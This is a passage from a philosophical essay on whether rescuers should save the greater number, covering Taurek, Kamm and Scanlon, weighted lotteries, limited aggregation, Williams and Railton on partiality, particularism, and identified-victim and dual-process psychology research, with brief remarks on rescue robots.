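Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger number without claiming that more deaths are worse. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, explains their argument with three people. At first only Alan and Bob need a medicine, and there isn't enough for both. Their claims are equal, so the rescuer may save either. Then Christine arrives, and the rescuer can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine. If the rescuer may still choose as before, Christine's life has made no difference to the decision, although it matters as much as Alan's or Bob's. Kamm and Scanlon conclude that her claim must break the tie.

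Doggett replies that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view, because a rescuer who saves Bob now has to save her too. He also points out that if a fourth person, Diane, joined Bob and Christine, Kamm and Scanlon would still send the boat to the same place. They don't think this wrongs Diane, so Christine's complaint can't just be that the boat's destination doesn't depend on her. Doggett seems right about this, but Christine might still want her life to affect whether the boat comes, not just who gets into it.

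Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objects that the argument reintroduces aggregation. Neither Bob's claim nor Christine's is stronger than Alan's, so a rescuer who only compared people one at a time would never find anyone with a stronger claim than Alan. Christine's claim tips the balance only in combination with Bob's, which means that the pair's combined claim outweighs Alan's.

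One answer is that Alan's claim and Bob's cancel out, leaving Christine's unopposed. Doggett finds this odd, because Bob still needs saving and it is hard to see how Christine's arrival could remove the reason to save him. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, responds to Otsuka by distinguishing several ways of comparing claims in pairs. In the passage Doggett quotes, Kamm balances each person on one side against one person on the other, and lets those left over in the larger group help determine which group to save.

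Kamm's method pairs people off without measuring how much welfare any of them would have, so it is not the utilitarian formula. But a rescuer still has to find out which side has someone left over, and that is very close to counting. Scanlon himself later said that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him the "least satisfactory" (quoted in Zhang, 2024, *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*).

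Tie-breaking is also a problem when the extra person has less to lose. In Doggett's example, Fred and George will both die without a medicine, and there is only enough for one. George needs slightly less than Fred, so if the rescuer saves him, the remainder can save Helga's finger. On the utilitarian formula, the rescuer should therefore save George, and Fred has no chance. Kamm thinks it would be disrespectful to Fred to take away his chance for so small a benefit. Doggett agrees that the rescuer may save Fred, but he doesn't think Kamm can explain why Christine's life breaks a tie and Helga's finger doesn't. Helga has something serious to lose, and one of the men will die whatever the rescuer does. Doggett concludes that Taurek was right.

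In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka argues that comparing people one at a time can leave a rescuer with no best option. In his example, four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and the rescuer has three pills. For three of the patients, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. For the fourth, each pill restores one limb.

| Option | Limbs restored to the three | Limbs restored to the fourth |
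|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

Moving up the table by one row takes a pill from the fourth patient, for whom it would restore one limb, and gives it to someone for whom it would restore two. A rescuer who always favours the individual with more at stake will therefore prefer option 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. But if she compares option 4 directly with option 1, she will prefer option 4, because the fourth patient would regain three limbs and nobody else would regain more than two. Her preferences are therefore circular, and she could keep switching between options indefinitely.

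Taurek can avoid the circle because he never said that a rescuer must help whoever has the most to lose. But he must then accept that a rescuer may save an arm instead of a life. A rescuer who adds up the limbs also avoids the circle, since option 1 restores six and option 4 restores three.

### Lotteries for rescue

Someone who thinks Taurek's coin flip risks too many lives, but doesn't want to leave David without a chance, could hold a lottery weighted by group size. With one person against five, the one would have a one-in-six chance of being saved and the five would have a five-in-six chance. The table compares this lottery with the other procedures and includes the case of one against fifty.

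| Procedure | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average saved, one against five | Average saved, one against fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 3 | 25.5 |
| Weighted lottery | 17% | 83% | 4.33 | 49.04 |
| Save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 5 | 50 |

If there are m people in the larger group and one in the other, a coin saves (m + 1)/2 people on average and a weighted lottery saves (m² + 1)/(m + 1). Compared with saving the larger group, the lottery saves (m − 1)/(m + 1) fewer people on average, which is always less than one. The loss from using the coin keeps growing with the size of the group. A weighted lottery therefore gives the single person a chance with a fairly small average loss of life, but with one against five, it still leads to an average of two extra deaths for every three uses.

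Jens Timmermann reached the same odds from a different starting point in *The individualist lottery* (2004). The rescuer draws one person's name at random, saves that person, and then saves anyone else who can be saved as well, without ever weighing the groups. The two lotteries can give different odds when groups overlap. Suppose a boat can reach A and B, or B and C, or D alone. A lottery weighted by group size would count B twice and give D one chance in five. Timmermann's lottery gives D one chance in four, because each of the four names is equally likely to be drawn.

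Every additional person changes the odds in such a lottery, so it meets Kamm and Scanlon's demand that each of them should make a difference. Scanlon still rejects these lotteries, as Doggett explains, because Christine's need is a reason to save her rather than to give her a ticket. Robert Huseby also rejects the individualist lottery in *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011). He argues that two recent defences of it fail once we set aside the appeal of its better results, and that non-consequentialists should toss a coin if they must choose between the two.

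John Broome's account of fairness helps to explain why a lottery appeals to people. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When people have equal claims to something divisible, such as food, each should get an equal share. A rescue cannot be divided, so people with equal claims to one can be given equal chances of it instead. David's claim is as strong as anybody else's, so fairness favours tossing a coin, which gives him the same chance as each of the five, over a weighted lottery. But Broome does not think fairness always decides what to do. Two more people would die on average if the rescuer tossed a coin than if the rescuer saved the five, and a rescuer may reasonably judge that fairness does not justify those deaths.

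Tossing a coin loses fewer lives on average when the groups are almost the same size. Rob Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, considers a group of 1,000,000 people and another of 1,000,001. He suggests that even if numbers count, it may be right to toss a coin here, because the value of the toss may be greater than the value of saving one more person. On average, the toss saves half a life fewer than choosing the larger group, but it gives a million people a chance they would otherwise not have. This seems to be the best case for tossing a coin, and the formula gives it no weight.

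Parfit agrees that it is in a way unfair for David to die because he happens to be alone. But he thinks tossing a coin would only move the unfairness to someone else, since the people who lose the toss have done nothing to deserve death either.

### Limbs, lives and headaches

Many people who would save five lives instead of one don't think that any number of small benefits can outweigh a life. In Scanlon's example, a technician named Jones is trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. If missing part of the match slightly lowers each viewer's welfare, the utilitarian formula implies that Jones should wait if enough people are watching. Scanlon thinks the rescuer need not ask how many are watching.

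Limited aggregation is the view that claims may be added up only when each is large enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* traces its appeal to the idea that a decision should respect everyone with a claim to be helped, including those the rescuer does not save.

Alex Voorhoeve proposed a test for "large enough" in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). A smaller harm is large enough if someone could permissibly protect himself from it instead of saving a stranger from the larger harm. Most people think a man may keep his arm even if a stranger dies as a result. Losing an arm is therefore relevant to losing a life, and enough lost arms can outweigh one death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches counts against a life. The test relies on the same kind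 of agent-relative permission that Parfit used against Taurek. If Helga could not permissibly let a stranger die to keep her finger, the test would also explain why the finger doesn't deprive Fred of his chance.

Limited aggregation runs into difficulty when harms come in several sizes. Suppose that saving ten arms is better than saving one life, saving a thousand fingers is better than saving ten arms, and curing a million headaches is better than saving a thousand fingers. On this view, saving the life is still better than curing the million headaches, so every option is worse than some other. Voorhoeve proposes judging all the claims in a choice against the strongest one present. If a life is at stake, the rescuer disregards the headaches, and also the fingers if losing one is too minor to weigh against a life. The rescuer then saves the ten arms.

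This gives her an answer, but the answer can depend on an option she doesn't take. She saves the fingers when her only other option is to save the arms, but she saves the arms when saving the life is a third option. A defender can say that the presence of someone who might die changes which complaints should count. Even so, it is strange for that to change her choice between arms and fingers when she isn't going to save the life, and this dependence makes the view hard to write as a single utility function.

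Risk creates another problem. Suppose a hundred million people have headaches, and one of them, nobody knows who, also has a fatal illness. A health service can cure either all the headaches or the illness. Each person might prefer the cure for headaches, since people regularly accept a tiny risk of death by driving to a pharmacy for painkillers. If the service follows that preference, it lets one person die in order to cure a hundred million headaches. Alastair Norcross made a related argument about speed limits in *Comparing Harms* (1997). A lower limit would save lives but slightly inconvenience many people, and most of us do not think it is wrong to keep the higher one.

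Parfit had already suggested that the intuition behind these cases may concern priority for the worst off rather than addition. The person who faces the largest harm is often the one who will end up worst off, and many people think he should have priority for that reason. To separate the two ideas, Parfit asks whether a rescuer should save one person with arthritis from going blind, or save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness may be a much larger harm, but the person with arthritis would end up no worse off than the others. If the rescuer should help the others once there are enough of them, the size of the single harm was not what mattered. Priority for the worst off is a less useful explanation for Jones, whose life may have gone very well before he got trapped.

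### Separate persons

Taurek says that people who want him to count lives are asking him to treat human beings as he would treat valuable objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, five of them in one room, he would save the five because together they are worth five times as much to him as the sixth. But he cares what happens to a person because it matters so much to that person. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, describes this as a contrast between losses to persons, which don't add up, and losses of persons, which we are not supposed to consider. Sanders thinks the numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive.

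The complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons is broader. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians extend to a whole society a way of choosing that is reasonable for one person. Someone can sensibly endure a painful visit to the dentist because he will benefit later, but if another person gets the benefit, nothing makes up for his loss. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no social entity that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good. There are only different people, and using one of them to benefit others gives him nothing in return.

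This is a serious objection to a doctor taking one patient's organs to save five. It has less force in a rescue case, because whether the rescuer saves David or the five, nobody who dies is compensated by the survival of the others. Someone could accept everything Rawls and Nozick say about separate lives and still save the five.

A related charge is that utilitarians treat people as fungible, meaning replaceable without loss by something of equal value. Banknotes are fungible, so someone who can keep only one of two ten-pound notes has no reason to mind which one she loses. If a utilitarian cares only about total welfare, people seem to matter to him only as containers for it, and he should be just as indifferent about which stranger he saves when he can save only one of two.

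Richard Yetter Chappell replies in "Value Receptacles" (2015) that a utilitarian need not value the total in this way. He can value each person's welfare separately, for its own sake, and so have a separate concern for each person in danger. When two strangers have equal claims and he can save only one, he is torn rather than indifferent, because his concerns for them are equally strong and saving one does nothing to satisfy his concern for the other.

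This is a good answer to the charge of fungibility, and ordinary life supports it. A mother who could save either one of her six children or the other five would very probably save the five. Nobody would infer that her children were interchangeable to her, or that she simply wanted to have as many children as possible.

But Chappell's reply doesn't change which people the utilitarian saves. Suppose one utilitarian cares about total welfare, and another cares separately and equally about each person's welfare. When the second weighs all of those concerns together, their combined strength depends on the same total, so both utilitarians rank every option in the same order. Both save the five and let David die. If two rescues are exactly equal, both utilitarians may toss a coin, but if one rescue would also save Helga's finger, both will choose it and leave Fred without a chance.

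Being torn could change the verdict if it meant that the two lives were not precisely comparable, because a small bonus on one side would then not settle which to save. But that is a further claim about value, and Chappell's reply does not depend on it. He describes a difference in the utilitarian's attitude, including whether the utilitarian has reason to regret David's death as a loss in its own right. David might be glad to know that the rescuer valued him separately, but he could still ask why five other people's separate claims should add up to a reason for letting him die.

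## Weighing relationships, attention and compassion

Parfit thought love for David might release the drug's owner from a duty to save five strangers. On this view, love is an excuse, and we need a moral principle to determine when the excuse is good enough. Bernard Williams thought people who love someone should sometimes be able to act without any such principle in mind.

### One thought too many

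Williams discussed the man who saves his wife in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), taking the case from the legal philosopher Charles Fried. The man can save either his wife or another person in equal danger, at no risk to himself. Fried thought it would be absurd to make him toss a coin, but felt he had to explain why. He suggested that the accident was already a sort of lottery, since chance had put the husband within reach, so he could prefer his wife without being unfair to the other person. Fried added that a ship's captain or a public health official might have to ignore personal ties.

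Williams replied that a man who relied on this explanation would have "one thought too many", because his motive would include the thought that morality permits him to save his wife.

The claim that the man may save his wife is different from the claim that he should not need a justification for saving her. Nearly everyone, including Fried, accepts the first claim. The second is much more controversial, and a theory cannot satisfy it just by giving the right verdict. If a formula added a large bonus to the value of a wife's survival, a husband who followed it would save her every time, but he would be saving her because of the bonus.

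Williams gave a further reason for the stronger claim. Deep attachments to particular people, he thought, will sometimes conflict with an impartial view, but a life without them would not have enough in it to give anyone a reason to go on living, let alone to be moral. He concluded that people cannot be required to put impartial morality first in every such conflict.

The stranger's family might still ask the man why he let the stranger drown. Most of them would probably accept "She was my wife" as an answer, but it is a justification, and they would accept it because they think a husband may save his wife over a stranger. Williams could reply that a man can owe other people an explanation afterwards without having needed one himself beforehand. That seems right, though it makes Williams's claim more modest than it first sounds.

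Fried's remark about captains matters more for a rescue robot, which has an official role but no spouse. It also applies to a triage doctor whose husband arrives in the next ambulance. Few people would blame her for wanting to treat him first, but a well-run hospital would ask a colleague to decide.

### Calculating less often

Peter Railton defended consequentialism against this sort of objection in "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984). He describes John, whose friend praises him for looking after his wife, Anne. John answers that people should help each other when they are in a special position to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might well be hurt by this answer. Juan, by contrast, looks after Linda because he loves her. If asked how this fits with morality, he can say that the world would be worse if people did not have relationships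 like theirs.

Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan doesn't work out the consequences each time he does something for Linda, but he would change how he lives if he came to believe it was not morally defensible.

In Railton's example, Juan and Linda live apart, and when she is feeling low, he could spend money on visiting her or give it to a charity that would dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepts that if the well would do more good, Juan does the wrong thing by visiting. But Juan may still have the best character for a person in his position, because a man who could abandon Linda whenever doing so would do more good might do less good over his whole life.

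This reply depends on the difference between a criterion, which defines what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is the way an agent should think when choosing. R. Eugene Bales set out the distinction in 1971, though Sidgwick had already held that general happiness could be the standard of right action without always being the best motive. In triage, a medic who spent two minutes estimating the expected welfare of each of thirty casualties would take an hour, and some of them would die in that time. If a quick series of checks saves more people, then using the checks is right by the utilitarian criterion itself.

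R. M. Hare developed a similar idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple learned rules, such as keeping promises and looking after their families. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone. A being with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses could always think this way. Hare thought people need critical thinking to choose the rules, settle conflicts between them, and handle unusual cases the rules may not fit. On this view, the husband can save his wife without thinking about general welfare, while critical thinking explains why it is good for people to have this habit.

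David McNaughton objected that people cannot keep the two levels separate. Someone who knows his everyday rules are only guidelines will probably feel less guilty about breaking them than someone who thinks breaking them is wrong in itself. Hare answered that it must be possible because he did his own moral thinking this way, but that is weak evidence about other people. Rescue cases also fit Hare's theory awkwardly, because they are often the kind of conflict in which he thought people should turn to critical thinking.

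Susan Wolf thinks replies of this type may miss Williams's point. In "One Thought Too Many" (2012), she says many readers fault the husband only for what he thinks at the waterside, and would not object if he had considered the question beforehand. Wolf argues that if his readiness to save his wife depends on first being satisfied that morality permits it, something may be missing from his love even when he never thinks about this during a rescue. Juan has that kind of reservation, since he would change his life if he thought it indefensible. It is not obvious that this makes him a worse husband, since most people would want a spouse who loved them deeply but would not kill an innocent person for them.

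The distinction between criterion and decision procedure is a good answer for Juan but a weaker one for a robot. Much of the argument for not calculating is that people are slow at it and tend to favour themselves. A robot can calculate quickly and, as Grau pointed out, need not have personal commitments that calculation could spoil. A utilitarian could still have it follow simple rules if its estimates were as poor as the SOFA scores turned out to be, but the reason would be unreliable data, which has little to do with Williams.

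### Attention to particular people

The sensitivity-based view also concerns how people think, but it places much of the moral effort at an earlier stage, in what they notice. Iris Murdoch gave the best-known example in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother-in-law thinks that her son's wife is common, noisy and childish, but she is always polite and never shows it. Later she admits to herself that she may be snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. She comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and pleasantly youthful. Her outward behaviour has not changed, and in one version of the story the daughter-in-law has already emigrated or died, but Murdoch thinks the mother-in-law has done something morally important.

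Murdoch called this attention, a term she borrowed from Simone Weil, and described it as a "just and loving gaze" directed at an individual. She thought that people can choose only within the world they see, so most of the choosing is done before the moment of choice. A utilitarian could agree that the mother-in-law's new view is more accurate and may have good effects later, but Murdoch claimed that seeing her daughter-in-law justly would be worthwhile even if it had no effects.

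In "Moral Perception and Particularity" (1991), Lawrence Blum describes two people sitting on an underground train while a woman with heavy shopping bags stands near them. One sees only a woman with bags, while the other sees that she is uncomfortable. Both could accept the rule that people should help others in discomfort, but only the second can apply it here. Formulas have the same limitation as rules, because someone has to recognise what a situation contains before using either.

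Martha Nussbaum goes further in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). Following Aristotle, she argues that a good judgement about a particular case can be a reason to revise a general rule, and that emotions are often part of seeing a case properly. Someone who knows her friend has died but feels nothing may not have fully taken it in. Nussbaum compares good judgement to improvising in a play, where an actor has to respond to what the others do. The actor also has to take account of the earlier scenes, so the comparison doesn't make every judgement acceptable.

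In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argues that nobody could turn this ability into a code. He treats a virtue such as kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. He thinks a kind person's judgements can be consistent without a statable principle behind them, contrary to what many philosophers assume. He supports this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add two, continues correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, insisting that he is going on in the same way. Giving him a second rule for applying the first would not help, because he could misunderstand that one too. McDowell argues that if even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, moral judgement can be rational without a formula behind it.

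This argument answers the charge that judgement without a code must be arbitrary. It doesn't prove that morality has no code, since adding two does have one. For that conclusion, McDowell appeals to experience, claiming that a thoughtful person who writes down her moral views as rules will sooner or later find a case where applying them mechanically seems wrong.

Jonathan Dancy gives a more systematic reason in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He defends particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of moral principles. He argues that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it. But if I find out you stole it from a library, I may have no reason to give it back to you. On this account, nobody can fix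 the weight of a consideration in advance, because it depends on the other facts.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that people learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If right acts shared no pattern, it would be hard to explain how anyone learns this. Brad Hooker raised a practical objection in the same year. People need to rely on one another, and it is hard to rely on a person who might decide that her promise to you gives her no reason to act. Dancy could accept that right acts share a complicated pattern that no one can state. That would explain the learning, but it would not reassure Hooker or anyone who had to certify a rescue robot.

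Nel Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), starts from relationships. Someone who cares for another person is absorbed in that person's situation and moved to act on their needs, and the relation is complete only when the other person receives the care and responds to it. Noddings concluded that we are not obliged to care for starving children in a distant country if we could not complete that relation without abandoning people already in our care. Many readers found this hard to accept, and in later work she said much more about distant strangers. Her account describes a nurse caring for one patient very well, but it gives little guidance on which of two patients the nurse should go to.

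### A promise during triage

Suppose a surgeon is treating people after a train crash. Ruth and Daniel both need immediate surgery, but she can operate on only one of them. Operating would raise Ruth's chance of survival by 0.50 and Daniel's by 0.55. If they survive, each would live another 40 years in good health. The expected gain is 20 life-years for Ruth and 22 for Daniel, so Daniel has priority under the formula.

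The surgeon then remembers that before Daniel arrived, she promised Ruth the next operation. Ruth gave up a place in the last ambulance to another hospital because of that promise. Many people would now think the surgeon should operate on Ruth, although neither patient's chances have changed.

A utilitarian can account for much of this. Breaking the promise would frighten Ruth, and if other patients heard about it, they might refuse to give up their places after the next crash. If those harms add up to more than two life-years, the surgeon should keep her promise. But if Ruth is now unconscious and nobody else heard the conversation, the harms almost disappear and the formula favours Daniel again. On a sensitivity-based view, Ruth's claim is as strong as when she was awake, because she trusted the surgeon's promise when she gave up her place.

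Giving the promise a value of three life-years would decide the case in Ruth's favor, but other details would change how much the promise mattered. If Ruth had seen Daniel before she lost consciousness and told the surgeon to take him first, she would have released the surgeon from the promise. If the surgeon had said "you're next" only to calm her down, and Ruth had known this and given up nothing, the promise would matter very little. If Daniel's gain were 0.95 instead of 0.55, operating on him would be worth 38 life-years, and most surgeons would probably break the promise and feel bad about it. A programmer could add each exception once someone had thought of it, but McDowell claims that the list would never be complete.

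If the surgeon has already opened Ruth's abdomen when Daniel arrives, the formula can account for the harm of stopping when estimating her chances. But a supporter of the German ban on ex-post triage would probably think Ruth has a claim as the surgeon's patient even if stopping did her no extra harm.

The promise is a good reason to favour Ruth, but the surgeon may be aware of it partly because she has spoken to Ruth and looked at her face. Daniel is behind a curtain, and a paramedic may have promised him something too. The surgeon's noticing one person's claim is a moral achievement only if it doesn't lead her to overlook someone else's.

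### Sympathy for one victim

Psychologists have studied this problem mainly through gifts to charity. The identified-victim effect is a tendency to give more to a particular person than to people who appear only as a statistic. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) mentions "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and received over $700,000 in donations. People also gave more than $48,000 to save a dog stranded on a ship near Hawaii.

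In the first experiment, researchers approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre and paid them $5 each for an unrelated survey. Each person then got a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children, which they could make privately in a sealed envelope. Some read facts about starvation in Africa, while others saw a picture of a little girl and a short description of her. Half of each group first read a brief lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics.

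| Average donation | Picture of one girl | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them give less to the girl. Averaged over both kinds of letter, donations fell from $2.00 to $1.31. Small and colleagues conclude that deliberate thought reduces sympathy for an identified victim without producing any for statistical victims. The lesson's wording might have implied that people give too much to identified victims, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 99 people to rule this out. In another experiment, they encouraged people to think either emotionally or analytically before donating.

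Their explanation in terms of sympathy is weaker because people who saw the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings correlated more strongly with donations when people saw the girl without the lesson (0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but this is only suggestive.

A more serious problem is that later researchers have struggled to find the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed replication by Maier and colleagues in 2024. In the original experiment, identifying the victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations that the other factors left unexplained. In the replication, it accounted for 0.0% (the 95% confidence interval reached only 0.3%). *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues,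 2024) repeated a different experiment online with 2,003 Americans. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* also classes this result as a failure, because people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

People's feelings may be easier to change than their donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports a series of experiments in which an identified child made people more emotional but not more willing to give. In one experiment, identifying the child even reduced giving. So it would be unwise to rely heavily on the difference between $2.83 and $1.17.

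A related finding is compassion fade, in which people feel and give less as the number of people in need rises. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked 208 Swedish students how much they would donate to a seven-year-old girl called Rokia, to a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or to both. The students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the pair. When another 168 students could give away money they had just earned, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5. This much smaller gap is statistically significant only on a test that assumes the direction of the difference in advance.

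In a later experiment, the muscles students use to smile were more active when they looked at one child than when they looked at two. The researchers could also reverse the fading by describing several children as a single unit. This suggests that people have trouble keeping many individuals in mind, as Murdoch's kind of attention requires.

None of these students had to choose between saving one child and saving two. In the first two experiments, each student saw either one child or both, and may not have known what the others saw. If Rokia had been drowning in one river and Moussa and a friend in another, the same students might well have saved the pair. The experiments are better evidence of how strongly people react to a need than of whom they would save if they saw both groups.

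### The rule of rescue

The bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the sense that we must try to save an identifiable person from imminent death, even when the money would do more good elsewhere. People don't ask about cost-effectiveness before throwing a rope to a drowning person, and Jonsen saw the same attitude in medicine.

Oregon met this problem in 1990, when state officials drafted a list that ranked medical treatments for poor patients largely by cost-effectiveness. David Hadorn, a doctor who analysed the list in 1991, pointed out that dental caps ranked just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can quickly kill the mother. A cap cost about $38 and the surgery about $4,015, so one operation cost as much as roughly 105 caps. The public found the ranking absurd, and Oregon revised it.

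The public's judgment does not by itself show bias. People may have pictured one frightened woman and found her more moving than 105 people with toothache, but a believer in limited aggregation would reach the same conclusion without picturing anyone, because a toothache is too minor to weigh against a life. The rule of rescue is harder to defend when the choice is between lives. If an expensive rescue for one trapped miner uses up money that would have prevented ten deaths on the roads, the ten victims, though nobody will ever be able to identify them, each lose as much as the miner would have.

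Shepley Orr and Jonathan Wolff (2015) suggest that health authorities use cost-effectiveness to decide which equipment and treatments to buy, and that doctors then do what they can for the patient in front of them. This division of work is close to the distinction between criterion and decision procedure, with a different institution in charge of each. It spares a doctor from thinking about budgets at the bedside, but it doesn't help her choose between two patients in front of her who need the same ventilator.

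### Who accepts the sacrifice

If compassion can mislead people, perhaps those who feel less of it judge better. The dual-process theory of Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, seems to offer some support for this. Greene thinks that quick emotional reactions support rules against harming people, while slower, controlled reasoning supports saving the greater number. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, a 2024 essay by Caviola and Greene, sets out the evidence.

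In the trolley problem, most people would divert the trolley towards one person to save five, but they would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. Later studies looked at patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that people need to bring emotion into their decisions. These patients can score well on intelligence tests, but they are more likely than other people to approve of pushing the man. In some studies, patients with damage to the hippocampus are less likely to approve of pushing him and report relying more on emotion. People also tend to give more utilitarian answers in a foreign language, apparently because it dampens their feelings.

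Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, asked which feelings were involved. Across three experiments, 2,748 people judged pairs of cases and completed an empathy questionnaire. Part of it measured empathic concern, meaning warmth and compassion towards people in distress, with a maximum score of 28.

| Case | Share who accepted the act | Concern of those who accepted | Concern of those who refused |
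|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a trolley onto one person | 62% | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| Push a man off a footbridge | 16% | 20.5 | 24.4 |
| Smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 16% | 20.8 | 24.5 |
| Take one patient's organs to save five | 17% | 19.9 | 24.5 |

The differences for the footbridge, the baby and the organs were moderate, while the small difference for the diverted trolley could easily be due to chance. People who accepted the harmful acts were about as good as everyone else at taking another person's point of view, and about as distressed by other people's emotions. Empathic concern didn't predict who would cheat on their taxes, so the finding isn't simply that uncaring people approve of anything.

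This result doesn't show that a utilitarian robot like the one in *I, Robot* chooses as uncaring people do, because that robot didn't push anyone off a bridge. The trolley case, where nobody has to touch a victim, is somewhat closer to a rescue, and there the two groups were about equally compassionate. A newer study, *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, likewise found that empathic concern reduced acceptance of harm only when the harm was personal.

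The philosopher Guy Kahane thinks it is a mistake to call these judgments utilitarian. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, points out that ordinary morality already gives weight to numbers and allows people to break some rules in an emergency. Someone who would push the man may just think that this is one of those emergencies. A utilitarian holds the much more demanding view that everyone's welfare matters equally and that we should always produce as much of it as possible. Rejecting the rule against pushing people doesn't make someone a utilitarian, since an egoist also rejects it when it suits him. One of the "personal" cases in Greene's original set asked whether it was appropriate to murder an annoying architect, which no utilitarian would recommend.

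*Impartial Beneficence* (Everett, 2023) describes evidence for separating support for instrumental harm, which means harming some people to help more, from support for impartial beneficence, which means caring equally about everybody's welfare. Everett and Kahane helped to develop a questionnaire that measures each separately. A typical item on impartial beneficence says that it is wrong to keep money you don't need if you could give it to causes that help people effectively. People with more empathic concern were less likely to accept instrumental harm but more likely to support impartial beneficence.

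Paul Conway, Greene and others replied in 2018 that sacrificial judgments do partly reflect concern for the greater good, as becomes clear when researchers measure that concern separately from aversion to harm. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of another method of separating the two, reports that people with more empathic concern were more sensitive to moral norms, but neither more nor less sensitive to consequences. This makes it hard to claim that compassionate people care less about how many survive. They may instead object more strongly to what someone has to do to save more people.

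Kahane and Everett successfully criticize the picture of the cold utilitarian, at least as a description of people who care impartially about others. But their questionnaire doesn't settle how to choose in a rescue either, because a person can believe that Ruth and Daniel matter equally and still toss a coin to choose between them.

### Debunking intuitions

A debunking argument tries to weaken a moral belief by showing that people hold it for a reason that has nothing to do with its truth. Greene uses one against some of the intuitions that count against utilitarianism. In one study that Caviola and Greene describe, 59% of people approved of flipping a switch to drop the man through a trap door onto the track, but only 31% approved of pushing him by hand. In both versions someone uses the man's body to stop the trolley. The difference comes from physical force, which hardly anyone thinks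 matters morally.

The argument is good within its limits, but its conclusion depends on a moral judgement as much as on the psychology. As the philosopher Selim Berker argued in 2009, it relies on the claim that physical force is morally irrelevant, which no brain scan could establish. Caviola and Greene agree that this is a value judgement but think it is uncontroversial.

It also explains only part of the reaction, since 41% of people did not approve even with the trap door. Some of them may have thought it wrong to use a person as a means, a view people can defend after long reflection. Similarly, critics of the organ-harvesting doctor object to killing a patient for his organs and would not change their minds if a machine did the cutting.

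The test is therefore whether people would still defend the cause of their reaction once they knew what it was. Nobody would defend giving a child priority because her photograph was clearer, or favouring Ruth because her bed was nearer, so reactions that depend on such things deserve less trust. Ruth's reliance on a promise easily passes the test, and for most people a man's love for his wife does too. Caviola and Greene suggest that evolution may explain why people favour those close to them. But evolution probably also explains why people care about suffering at all, and utilitarians don't consider that a reason to stop caring about it.

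Showing that compassion is biased doesn't show that adding up welfare is right. Small and colleagues say their results can't establish whether people give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones, only that they are inconsistent. Someone who gave nothing to either would be consistent. Taurek's coin and a lottery weighted by group size are also free of this bias, since both give David the same chance whether or not anyone knows his name. A utilitarian who wants to rule out these alternatives needs a separate argument for adding people's welfare together, such as Parfit's.

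We can also correct compassion without abandoning it. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example discovered that she was prejudiced and responded by looking again. If the surgeon suspects that she favours Ruth because she can see Ruth's face, she can draw back the curtain and talk to Daniel. With thirty casualties, she wouldn't have time to do this for everyone and would probably do better with a list.

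## Writing moral considerations into a utility function

The surgeon who promised Ruth the next operation could keep her word and still follow a formula, as long as somebody had valued the promise at three life-years. A machine that chose this way would still be calculating, but it would maximise the expected value of a function that counts promises as well as years of life, instead of maximising expected welfare. A designer might hope to add whatever else critics say the machine ignores. Most of these considerations can be added, though often with drawbacks, but a few don't fit into any single function.

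### Utility without welfare

The general formula for expected utility is

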